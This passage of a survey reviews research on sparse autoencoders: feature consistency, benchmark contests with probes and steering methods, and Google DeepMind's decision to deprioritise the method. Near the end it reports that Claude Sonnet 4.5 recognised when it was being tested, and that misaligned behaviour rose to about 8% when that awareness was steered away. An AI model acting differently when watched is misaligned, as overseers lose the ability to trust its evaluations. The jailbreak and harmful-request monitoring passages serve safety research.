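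Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for similar structure in different language models. They paired latents that tended to fire on the same tokens, then tested whether the paired directions were arranged similarly in both models. One test finds the linear combinations of the two models' directions that correlate most strongly. For middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, the score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. A stricter test, which compares the distances between latents, gave only 0.195, though random pairings scored almost zero.

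These results apply to a selected minority of latents. Lan and colleagues removed pairs that mainly responded to punctuation or shared no top tokens, and they allowed each latent only one partner. This typically left about 20% of the pairs. The two models seem to arrange some related concepts in similar ways, but that is a much weaker similarity than having the same list of features.

### What changes in a larger dictionary

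When researchers train a larger dictionary, one latent often splits into several narrower ones, as Bricken and colleagues' base64 latent did. This is called feature splitting. It might be harmless if it only added detail, like dividing "dog" into breeds, but that would require a small dictionary to cover everything in a large one, only more coarsely.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether dictionaries of different sizes find the same features by moving latents between them, which they call stitching. Suppose a feature has strength 1 and the small dictionary already reconstructs it perfectly. Adding a latent for the same feature from a larger dictionary brings the reconstructed strength to 2 and raises the squared error from 0 to 1. If the small dictionary had missed the feature, the new latent would cut the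 error from 1 to 0.

On GPT-2 Small, latents in a larger dictionary tended to improve reconstruction when their highest cosine similarity with any latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7, so the smaller dictionary had missed some information altogether. When the dictionary grew from 768 to 1,536 latents, 657 of the 1,536 fell below this threshold. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and its closest counterparts in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it.

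The remaining latents overlapped with ones in the smaller dictionary, so Leask and colleagues swapped them in. By adding new latents and swapping overlapping ones, they moved step by step from 768 latents to 12,288, and reconstruction improved on average. But some replacements resembled several of the old latents, which looks more like combining than splitting.

Overlap between dictionaries of different sizes also varies by layer. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) reports that, in a transformer trained on molecules, over 80% of a smaller dictionary's latents at layer 1 reappeared in one twice as large, using a cosine similarity threshold of 0.9. In layers 3 to 5, only 55–65% did.

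### Two colours and two shapes

Suppose a network represents red, blue, square and triangle with four perpendicular directions of length one. Each input has one colour and one shape, both at strength 1. Two different dictionaries of four latents can reconstruct every activation exactly:

| Dictionary | Latents | Active on a red square | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | red, blue, square, triangle | red at 1, square at 1 | 2 |
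| Combined | red square, red triangle, blue square, blue triangle | red square at √2 | 1.41 |

As with absorption, training favours the combined dictionary because it is sparser, even though the network represents colour and shape separately. But absorption occurs only when one feature implies another, and here the colour does not predict the shape.

Dictionary size affects whether an autoencoder learns individual features or combinations of them. With ten colours and ten shapes, it needs 20 latents to represent each colour and shape separately and 100 to represent every combination, so only a large dictionary has room for all the combinations. *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* made the general argument that an L1 penalty can favour common combinations over individual features, and *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* tested the idea on artificial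 data.

New data can reveal the difference. If blue triangles never appeared in training, a combined dictionary would have only the other three latents. To rebuild a blue triangle, it would have to add "blue square" to "red triangle" and subtract "red square", which it normally can't do because latents can't take negative values. The separate dictionary could still rebuild the blue triangle.

### Breaking latents into parts

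Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in a real dictionary by training a second sparse autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. The second autoencoder had 2,304 latents for 49,152 directions from a GPT-2 dictionary, and it used about four latents to describe each direction. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

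Many of these parts resembled latents in ordinary dictionaries of a similar size. Given the labels of a latent's parts, a language model chose that latent's label from five options correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing.

This is good evidence that latents in large dictionaries share components, but weaker evidence that the components are the network's basic units. The second autoencoder had to describe 21 directions for each of its own latents, so it had to reuse parts across directions whether or not the original latents were basic. It also explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and the rest could include something specific to Einstein. The multiple-choice test was also fairly easy, because the wrong answers came from random latents and a rough match in topic would often be enough.

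Leask and colleagues call a set of units "canonical" if it is unique, complete and impossible to divide further. They conclude that making dictionaries larger is unlikely to produce a canonical set, because small dictionaries are incomplete and large ones contain latents that can be divided. This is a strong objection to choosing one size and treating its latents as the definitive list. It doesn't show that no canonical set exists, and Leask and colleagues are unsure whether one does. They studied two language models, and none of their dictionaries were as large as Anthropic's.

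### Whether a useful description has to be unique

Paulo and Belrose suggest treating a dictionary as a practical way to divide up the activation space rather than a list of the features the model uses. On that view, disagreement between runs isn't necessarily a failure, because two different dictionaries can both describe the activations accurately.

Song and colleagues accept that exploring a single run has value, but they think stronger claims need measured consistency across runs. If latents change with every run, researchers have to relabel them, and a circuit built from them is hard to replicate. Nelson and colleagues call consistency a "bare minimum" for some uses, because two different accounts of the true mechanism can't both be right. The colour-and-shape example supports this argument only against claims that the latents are the units the network computes with, because both dictionaries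 describe the activations exactly.

How much instability matters therefore depends on the use. Someone who finds a latent that steers a model well can save its direction and test it, even if another run would not have found it. An auditor who wants to show that a model has no feature for deception has a much harder task, because the latent might be missing from any given run. If such a latent appears in half of all runs, four runs have a 94% chance of including it. If it appears in 5% of runs, the auditor needs 45 runs for a 90% chance.

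Combining runs can make a dictionary more consistent. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one. The method requires several training runs and discards the rare latents that an auditor might need.

Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that recurrence across runs doesn't by itself validate a latent's meaning. Separate runs can make the same mistake, since absorption appeared in every autoencoder that Chanin and colleagues tested. Runs can also disagree without being wrong. When Song and colleagues gave an autoencoder 160 latents for 80 artificial features, its directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with the true ones, but only 0.77 with those from another run. The extra latents gave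 each run several good ways to represent the same feature.

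## Contests with simpler methods

Someone who wants to use a dictionary cares whether it does a job better than the alternatives, and may not care whether another training run would produce the same one. Researchers can test how well it does the job without knowing a model's true features, because many practical tasks have checkable answers.

A good score for a sparse autoencoder means little without a strong baseline on the same task. The baseline should be the best result someone could get with the same labels and effort but without a sparse autoencoder. Several early successes shrank or disappeared when researchers improved the baseline.

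### What AUROC measures

Many of these contests test how well each method detects a concept in text. The method gives every text a score, and a higher score means the concept is more likely to be present. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. As the threshold for flagging a text varies, the curve plots the share of texts with the concept that are flagged against the share of texts without it that are flagged.

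The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. If three positive texts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two negative texts score 0.5 and 0.1, the positive text scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold or on how common the concept is, so a high AUROC doesn't rule out the false-alarm problem that rare concepts cause. If the scores of positive and negative texts follow bell curves of equal width and the AUROC is 0.95, a threshold that catches half of the positives also flags 1% of the negatives.

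### 113 datasets and four difficult conditions

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks for *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, such as judging whether a headline had run on the front page, whether one sentence follows from another, or whether an athlete plays basketball. The researchers included Nanda and Rajamanoharan, who had helped develop several of the autoencoder designs they tested.

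They took the layer 20 activation of Gemma 2 9B at the last token of each text. For the sparse autoencoder probes, they selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between positive and negative examples, then fitted a logistic regression to those latents. The baselines were five standard classifiers that used the raw activation, including logistic regression, nearest neighbours and a small neural network.

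With plenty of clean data, a probe on the raw activation should do well, and a sparse autoencoder loses some information. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore expected latents to help most under difficult conditions, and they tested four:

- **Scarce data:** between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
- **Class imbalance:** a share of positive examples anywhere from 5% to 95%.
- **Corrupted labels:** up to half of the training labels flipped at random.
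- **Shifted data:** eight tasks with a different kind of text at test time, such as translations, or cartoon characters in place of historical figures.

Their main comparison used a rule they call the "quiver of arrows". It imitates someone who tries every available method, keeps the one with the highest AUROC on validation data, and uses it on new data. They tested whether adding sparse autoencoder probes to the available methods improves the final result. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.91 in validation and a latent-based probe scores 0.92, so the rule selects the latent-based probe. If logistic regression then scores 0.90 on the test data and the latent-based probe scores 0.88, adding the extra method has lowered the final AUROC by 0.02.

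Under ordinary conditions, the rule picked a sparse autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. With scarce or imbalanced data, it picked one for up to 40 tasks, but average performance did not meaningfully improve at any amount of data or degree of imbalance. The rule can't work when the validation data are corrupted or unlike the test data, so in those two conditions the researchers compared one sparse autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression, which did better on average in both.

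Some of the choices favoured the baselines. The researchers used layer 20 because the baselines did best there, and including several sparse autoencoder probes made the selection rule more likely to pick one that had done well in validation by luck. But the sparse autoencoder probes also lost on average in direct comparisons, so the selection rule can't explain the result.

In one failure on shifted data, a latent that detects the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it doesn't fire on the French phrase. Evidently not every latent with a simple label works across languages, although the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet did.

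Across eight kinds of autoencoder trained on Gemma 2 2B, from the original ReLU version to Matryoshka, newer designs gave slightly better probing results, but the trend was not statistically significant.

### How early successes faded

Some of the results at first seemed to favor the sparse autoencoder. One task used CoLA, an established dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent, from a dictionary of about a million latents, seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences, and when it fired on a sentence labelled grammatical, the label often looked wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models vote on 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority disagreed with 25% of the labels.

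They later found that ordinary logistic regression, trained on the same faulty labels, could also expose the errors. The latent was still right considerably more often than logistic regression on sentences where the vote had overturned the label. But the two had about the same accuracy overall, so the latent must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences.

Another dataset contained text written by people and by ChatGPT. A latent that fires mainly on full stops and other punctuation separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, which led the researchers to a flaw in the data. The ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop, and the human ones with a space. Again, a baseline could have revealed this, because the logistic regression classifier responded most strongly to punctuation when the researchers ran it over 2.8 million tokens of other text.

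An earlier Anthropic study reported that probes on latents slightly outperformed probes on raw activations. It summarised each passage by taking each latent's highest value on any token, and it did the same with each dimension of the raw activations for the baseline. This is a poor way to summarise raw activations, because a single dimension of the residual stream may not mean anything by itself.

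Kantamneni and colleagues tried to reproduce the advantage. Probes that used latents at the last token beat the baselines on only 2.2% of datasets. Taking each latent's highest value across the passage raised this to 19.6%, but the baselines still used only the last token. When the researchers added a baseline that learns one direction for weighting tokens and another for detecting the concept, the win rate fell to 8.7%.

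### AxBench: detection and steering

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested concept detection and steering on two layers each of the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each layer, it took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for latents. A language model wrote examples of each concept, and the supervised methods trained on 144 examples per concept, half of them negative. The detection test also included difficult negatives, such as texts that use a related word in another sense.

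Difference-in-means, the simplest of the supervised methods, subtracts the average activation on negative examples from the average on positive ones and uses the result as the concept's direction. ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, trains a single direction for both detection and steering. LoRA is a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of extra weights.

For steering, a language model gave each response 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes the total zero. These are the averages over the four layers:

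| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Latent with the matching Neuronpedia label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen using the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Classifier that counts words | 0.914 | Not applicable |

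The low detection score of 0.695 is mostly due to unreliable labels. When Wu and colleagues ignored the Neuronpedia label and chose whichever latent best separated the training examples, the score rose to 0.917, closing about nine tenths of the gap to difference-in-means. However, a classifier that only counts words did almost as well, so the task didn't require much understanding of the text.

Choosing the latent this way didn't help with steering. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that sparse autoencoders did poorly partly because automatic labels tend to describe individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

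### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that most of the steering gap comes from picking the wrong latents. A latent that detects a concept in the input may do little to make the model write about it. In Gemma 2, latents in early layers mostly matched the tokens that made them fire, those in later layers mostly promoted particular output tokens, and few latents did both.

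To find good latents for steering, Arad and colleagues first list the 20 tokens that a latent's decoder direction would promote most if it fed straight into the model's output. They then run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," with the latent turned up strongly, and find the token from the list that now ranks highest. With r as this token's rank, p as its probability and V as the size of the vocabulary, they compute

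(1 − r/V) × p

The output score is this value minus the corresponding value without the change. For a token near the top of the ranking, it is close to the token's probability.

One latent that fires on "primary" has an output score of almost zero. Turning it up moderately had no clear effect, and turning it up further made the model repeat "school". A latent for "hair" has an output score of 0.81, and turning it up produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

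Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench steering test on Gemma 2 9B:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Latents, as reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Latents, repeated without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as reported in AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, as reported in AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, as reported in AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

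They describe a two- to threefold improvement, but part of it appeared before they selected any latents. At layer 31, repeating the test without selection accounts for about three quarters of the gain, perhaps because the instructions differed or the language model judged the responses inconsistently. They didn't rerun the other methods, which might also have scored higher on a second run. Selecting latents raised the score over the repeated test by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31.

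The selected average also leaves out every concept whose latent failed the threshold. Someone steering toward one of those concepts would need another latent or another method.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automatic labels instead. They ran posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, through Gemma 2 9B and matched latents to the tags users gave the posts, such as "baseball". On several forums, steering with the best-matched latents worked about as well as LoRA did in AxBench. Additionally filtering the latents by output score made only a modest difference, so better labels may be enough to find many useful latents.

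But the LoRA result came from different concepts, and prompting also did better on those, which suggests that they were easier. Prompting still beat the latents. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that prompting is a hard standard, because developers train chat models to follow prompts. It is still the right standard for someone who only wants to control the output.

### Steering the output language

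Prompting is not always the best way to steer a model. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) tests whether a method can make a model answer in a chosen language, using 70 questions in each of 32 languages. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of answers in the right language and their relevance to the question. On Llama 3.1 8B, plain difference-in-means scored 84.5 out of 100, while the same method applied in latent space scored 42.3. Changing language-specific neurons scored 80.1, prompting about 67, and directions from supervised linear probes 48.6.

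The difference between 84.5 and 42.3 doesn't show that individual latents are bad at representing languages. The latent version averages all the latent values for the target language and for the source language, subtracts one average from the other, and decodes the result. Because the decoder is linear, this gives

D(z̄_target − z̄_source) = (average x̂ for the target) − (average x̂ for the source)

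where D holds the decoder directions, z̄ is a list of average latent values and x̂ is a reconstruction. With perfect reconstruction, this would be exactly the same direction as plain difference-in-means at that layer. The gap must therefore come from reconstruction error or from differences in how the two methods were set up. *CLaS-Bench* itself suggests reconstruction error as a cause, along with training data that may not have covered every language well. The latent version scored 85.4 for Chinese but only 10.0 for Japanese.

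Sparse autoencoders were available for only five of the model's layers, and plain difference-in-means did best at layer 20 while the latent version did best at layer 25. Because of these differences, Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that the benchmark shows one complete procedure outperforming another, and that they can't attribute the gap to the dictionary alone.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

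In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to make small Gemma models forget hazardous biology. They used multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 possible orders of the options, so lucky guesses were unlikely to count as knowledge. They then looked for latents that fired often on text about bioweapons and rarely on Wikipedia.

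Setting such latents to zero did not work. In one example, a latent for natural selection fired on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. Setting it to zero left the probability of the correct answer above 0.99. Forcing it to about −20 wherever it fired made the model give a wrong answer with equally high probability.

On Gemma 2 2B, editing latents removed about as much knowledge as RMU, a fine-tuning method that scrambles a model's activations on dangerous topics and tries to preserve them elsewhere. Editing latents did more damage than RMU to answers on unrelated subjects such as history and geography, but it raised the prediction loss on ordinary web text less.

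Farrell and colleagues also tested whether the latents' directions mattered by keeping the same rule for when to intervene but pushing the activation along random directions. This removed much less knowledge from Gemma 2 2B but worked just as well on the older Gemma 2B. In the older model, the latents may have served only to detect biology, and any large disruption may have been enough to spoil the answers.

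Later work changed how researchers use the latents. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) argues that unlearning with SAEs can be effective if the wider context determines when to intervene. *CRISP* (2025) uses latents to decide what to suppress, then trains the model itself to suppress it, so the model no longer needs edits as it runs. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that studies of this kind can't be ranked until they use the same target knowledge, the same tests of what the model should retain, and the same attempts to recover the removed knowledge.

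### Where sparse autoencoders won

In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues reported that sparse autoencoders clearly outperformed simpler methods at stopping a model from using regular expressions (compact patterns for matching text) when it writes code. According to Kantamneni and colleagues, setting the autoencoder's latents to zero prevented regular expressions better than the baselines did when labelled examples were scarce. Wu and colleagues describe the result as Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other method tested did better on one goal without doing worse on another.

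Kantamneni and colleagues list two more successes. Marks and colleagues removed gender from the profession classifier, and Smith and Brinkmann used latents to find undesirable patterns in a preference model, which predicts which answers people will like.

In the regular-expression and gender cases, the aim was to remove something specific from a model without good labelled data. In the gender and preference-model cases, readable latents also let people notice or judge unlabelled patterns. Scarce labels can't be the whole explanation, because latents gave no advantage in detection on average, even with very few examples. Removal may differ from detection because the edit has to leave everything else unchanged, and a direction fitted to a few examples can easily include unrelated properties.

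That explanation is a guess based on three cases. Each study examined a single example in detail, and Kantamneni and colleagues note that the baselines varied in rigour. The advantage in the gender case disappeared in a later comparison where gendered words were deleted.

### Is a supervised probe bound to win?

A common objection is that these contests are unfair. A supervised probe is trained on labelled examples of a concept, so it can search every possible direction for the best one, while a sparse autoencoder is limited to directions it learned without those labels.

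This argument is good when labels are plentiful, but much weaker when they are scarce. Suppose one of 16,384 latents matches the concept exactly, and each labelled example rules out half of the remaining candidates. Fourteen examples would be enough to find it, since 2¹⁴ is 16,384. An ordinary linear probe on Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 weights to learn. A good dictionary should therefore have a realistic chance of outperforming the linear probe when there is little data, yet Kantamneni and colleagues found no benefit on average. They concede that even a model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage.

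Training on labels doesn't guarantee good steering either. In AxBench, the linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the latents, scoring 0.098 against their 0.165. In the language benchmark, the supervised probe directions did only slightly better than the latent version and much worse than difference-in-means.

The objection is strongest on discovery, which these contests mostly don't test. AxBench took its list of concepts from the labels of latents, so the supervised methods started from concepts a sparse autoencoder had already supplied. In the CoLA and ChatGPT examples, the researchers noticed the problem through a latent and only later confirmed that logistic regression could reveal it. Kantamneni and colleagues also point out that a baseline classifier gives a single direction to interpret, while latents can show several separate patterns. They add that websites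 such as Neuronpedia make latents quick to inspect.

Once somebody has named a concept, however, labels can be very cheap. Generating AxBench's training examples with a language model cost less than $0.00006 per example, so 144 examples cost less than a cent. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a well-tuned supervised probe when the target is known, and trying simple directions such as difference-in-means before training a dictionary for steering. They see a stronger case for sparse autoencoders when one dictionary can help with many questions, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

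## Google DeepMind's test and its decision to deprioritise the method

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, had devoted substantial resources to sparse autoencoders. In an early progress update, the team said its two main goals were to scale them to larger models and to do more basic science on them. Nanda later told the 80,000 Hours podcast that producing Gemma Scope, the team's public collection of sparse autoencoders, took about 20 petabytes of storage and roughly as much computing power as training GPT-3.

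In March 2025, the team announced that it was giving this research lower priority. The post, *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, has eight authors, with Lewis Smith and Senthooran Rajamanoharan first and Nanda last. Its main evidence was an experiment on detecting harmful requests.

### Why the team wanted a practical test

Some researchers hoped that a model has a definite set of true concepts and that latents would capture them. Smith and colleagues thought current autoencoders clearly fell far short of this, and they weren't sure such a set exists. But an imperfect tool might still help reveal, for example, whether a model is only pretending to share its developers' aims.

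Reconstruction error and L0 don't show whether sparse autoencoders are good enough for ambitious purposes. The Google DeepMind team reasoned that if the autoencoders will eventually serve such purposes, they should already let people do something new. It therefore looked for a task that could be described without mentioning interpretability, and compared the autoencoders with strong baselines on it. Beating the baselines would be ideal, but coming close with a different method would also be encouraging. If the autoencoders failed, the task could still be used to test later designs.

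The premise is debatable, because new methods often start out worse than mature ones. Nanda acknowledged this in the 80,000 Hours interview, but still thought that a method that will be useful in two years is probably doing something useful now. Defenders can always reply that sparse autoencoders will catch up in another year, a position Nanda called unfalsifiable, though possibly true.

### Harmful requests in disguise

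The task was to recognise prompts in which the user asks for something harmful. The correct label depended only on the request, so a harmful prompt counted as harmful even if the model agreed to help.

The team chose this task because it expected latents to have an advantage. A linear probe can put weight on all 3,584 dimensions of the activation, so it can pick up incidental properties of its training examples. A sparse probe that uses a few latents for concepts like danger or violence should be less prone to this, and so should work better on new kinds of prompts.

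For training, the researchers took harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. They disguised some of the harmful requests with jailbreaks, wordings such as role-play that are designed to make a model comply. They also turned some harmful texts into harmless requests, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. A probe that only looked for dangerous words would misclassify these harmless requests.

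The shifted test set came from other collections, including one of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. It also used different jailbreaks and different harmless tasks. There were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 shifted examples.

All the probes used layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, the layer that gave the most reliable results. Taking each latent's highest value on any token worked about as well as using only its value at the marker that ends the user's turn. The researchers suspected that the model naturally gathers information about the request at that marker.

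### Near-perfect linear probes

| | Training | New prompts of the same kind | Shifted prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of a linear probe on the activation | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Performance lost by probing the original autoencoder's reconstruction | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Performance lost after further training on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

No single latent could fit even the training set. Sparse probes with about 20 latents fitted it and worked on new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the shifted prompts, where the team had expected them to beat the linear probe. Five latents were enough to close most of the gap, and in some cases the best single latent came close to the linear probe.

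One possible reason was the data used to train the autoencoders. The team had trained its published autoencoders for chat models on general training text formatted as user prompts, without any of the models' own replies. The researchers then used chat data both to train new autoencoders and to continue training the old ones. The two approaches helped about equally, but each closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

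Smith and colleagues also tried resetting some latents before the extra training, and adding the probing task's prompts to the training data. Neither made a significant difference. They found this curious and thought a larger probing dataset might reveal differences that their own was too noisy to show.

The restriction to a few latents can't explain the whole gap. When the researchers trained an ordinary linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction, its score barely fell on familiar kinds of prompts but fell by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. If that figure is a difference in AUROC, a random harmful prompt would score below a random harmless one about 5 times in 100, instead of about once in 1,000. The reconstruction error therefore seems to contain information that helps the probe with unfamiliar prompts.

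### A latent for question marks

In an early version of the experiment, one of the latents that best separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers then found that only Alpaca contained questions and all the harmful examples were instructions, so a probe could do well using punctuation alone. They removed this and other formatting differences, such as prompts that ended in brackets, before running the main experiment.

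This was the autoencoders' one clear success in the project, and it also helped the linear probes they were being compared with. Without the corrections, the probes would presumably have learned to rely on punctuation and done worse on the shifted prompts.

The researchers weren't sure they would have noticed the problem using only linear probes. But Kantamneni and colleagues had shown that linear probes can reveal similar flaws. Smith and colleagues also pointed out that this check doesn't require an autoencoder for the model being monitored. The flaw is in the data, so latents from a smaller open model could reveal it.

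### Four explanations and a ceiling

Both kinds of probe did almost perfectly on new prompts of the familiar kind, so neither had simply memorised its training examples. The sparse probes must have relied more on cues that stopped working when the kind of prompt changed. The team proposed four explanations and guessed that several of them applied:

| Possible explanation | What it would imply |
|---|---|
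| Harmful intent isn't a simple combination of a few concepts that the model uses | Even a perfect dictionary might do badly with few latents |
| The relevant latents don't match their concepts cleanly | Better training might help |
| Some of the relevant directions are missing from the dictionary | Better training might help |
| The dictionary represents misleading cues as well as it represents the real ones | Removing the misleading latents might help |

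To see how the first explanation could work, suppose harmful intent is the sum of 100 independent cues with equal weight. A sparse probe with perfect latents for 20 of them would have a correlation of only √(20/100), or 0.45, with the total. A linear probe could add up all 100. The team thought this would be a fundamental problem if it means that sparse autoencoders don't isolate the concepts people need. It could also just mean that people define harmful intent loosely, but then the linear probe's strong performance on new prompts would be surprising.

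The drop in performance when probing the reconstruction is some evidence that directions are missing. Misleading latents seem a less likely cause, since the researchers had already cleaned up the misleading cues they found in the data.

The linear probe's AUROC of 0.999 on the shifted prompts also limits what the experiment could show. The latents could realistically only match the probe or do worse, so the result doesn't show how they would compare on a task where linear probes fail. They could still have matched the probe here, but they did worse.

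Nanda warned in the 80,000 Hours interview that people would probably be too impressed by the 99.9% figure. The probe detected harmful requests, not harmful intentions in the model. It worked on jailbroken prompts because the model still represented the request as harmful even when the jailbreak stopped it from refusing. But people had had little chance to design prompts that fool such probes, so nobody knew how well the probes would work in public use.

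### What the team decided

Smith and colleagues called these results disheartening, but said they alone weren't enough to justify a change of direction. Other studies had found negative results at about the same time, including those by Kantamneni and colleagues on probing and Farrell and colleagues on unlearning, and the AxBench study on steering. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* described the probing study's results as "substantially more negative" than those the same researchers had posted a few months earlier.

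Sparse autoencoders had few successes against good baselines, and the team thought most of these involved niche settings or simple concepts, such as whether a text is a regular expression. The team didn't put much weight on any single failure, since nobody knew which tasks suited the method. But it reasoned that if sparse autoencoders were a big step forward, tasks where they beat the baselines should have been easier to find. Known flaws, such as absorption and low sensitivity, added to the team's doubts.

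The team therefore decided to do less basic research on understanding and improving sparse autoencoders, at least in the short term. It planned to work instead on comparing related models, studying models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpreting models that reason at length before answering. It also suspected that the field had over-invested in the method. It thought related techniques such as transcoders were also unlikely to transform interpretability soon and might never do so.

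Google DeepMind kept sparse autoencoders as a tool and was particularly hopeful about using them to investigate puzzling model behaviour. It also wanted other researchers to continue working on them, but to spend less effort on improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. It suggested that they pick a known flaw, work out its cause and test a remedy, and gave Matryoshka training as a good example. It also suggested using less compute for training, since a practical tool may not need the best possible dictionary.

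The evidence supports deprioritising sparse autoencoders much more strongly than abandoning them. They did worse than simple baselines in a few tests, which is a good reason to move some researchers to other work but doesn't rule out uses that nobody has tested.

### The replies

People argued about the post on X and in its comments. Sam Marks, who had worked on removing gender from the profession classifier, objected that the experiment didn't test whether autoencoders break activations down completely and cleanly, because even with a perfect dictionary, a probe restricted to a few latents might not generalise better. According to Marks, the team had instead tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. A negative answer would be a problem for interpretability in general, not specifically for sparse autoencoders. Marks thought a fairer test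 would let people read the latents and choose which ones the probe could use.

The example with 100 cues supports this objection to the sparse probes. But the objection doesn't explain why the linear probe on the reconstruction, which could use every latent's contribution, still did worse on the shifted prompts. Nanda replied that a result slightly below the baseline would have been fine, but that such a large gap suggested the autoencoders had failed to find the right concepts. Nanda also said that team members disagreed about how much weight to give this one experiment. Another member, Arthur Conmy, had become less optimistic about interpretability more broadly.

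Many people had hoped that sparse autoencoders would lead to an exhaustive and accurate account of what a model computes. Marks agreed that they should be disappointed, but doubted that such an account would be much more valuable than a vague one. Marks also argued that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague interpretability should already be useful. This is close to the team's own premise, so Marks and the team disagreed mainly about which tasks to test.

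Marks estimated that only about 35% of interpretability's expected value comes from discovering problems nobody anticipated, and that most of the rest comes from cases where no available data can isolate the part of a model's thinking that matters. For example, a model might tell people what it believes is correct, or what they already think is correct. If both behaviours would produce the same answers in all the labelled examples, a probe trained on those labels can't distinguish between them, but someone who can read the latents might be able to. Another commenter doubted that this would be a problem in practice if researchers put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability.

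A different commenter complained that the test started from a human concept and then looked for it in the model. A linear probe learns the concept that the labels define, but the model may use a slightly different one, which the commenter called "schmarmful" intent. A latent that matched the model's concept perfectly would score worse than the probe, even though it might predict the model's behaviour better. The commenter suggested testing whether latents can predict behaviour, such as whether the model will refuse a request.

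This is a good reason not to treat the result as evidence about the model's own concepts, but it is a weaker objection to the team's decision, because someone who wants to catch harmful requests needs to detect what people mean by harmful. Nanda later accepted that the autoencoder might have been "doing its job right" and that the model might not have represented harmful intent as such, but thought it was enough that a probe could combine what the model did represent into the concept people care about.

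### Later statements and Gemma Scope 2

In July 2025, Nanda told 80,000 Hours that the post was deliberately a little provocative, to help shift the field's attention, and that people had often misread it as saying that sparse autoencoders are terrible or don't work. Nanda considered them a fairly useful tool, especially for suggesting hypotheses when researchers don't know what they are looking for. Nanda also thought that models might represent deception in a messier way than expected, in which case sparse autoencoders might reveal things that probes miss.

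Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, is more critical of how the team worked. In the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, the team improved measures such as reconstruction error but learned little about whether the method could make activations readable. Nobody knew how low the error needed to be, or what lowering it would allow people to do. The team concluded that it would have progressed faster if it had measured success on practical tasks.

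The post also mentions a result in the method's favour. Nguyen and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders seemed better for building classifiers that detect personal information, although the autoencoders did worse when the data were only in English.

The post also discusses tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0% but which had also become much better at recognising when it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from the difference between a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not beat it. Nanda's team would have expected sparse autoencoders to make this kind of steering easier. In a talk that month, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) again called them "actually pretty great" for generating unexpected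 hypotheses, but said they had done worse than simpler methods when researchers already knew the concept they wanted.

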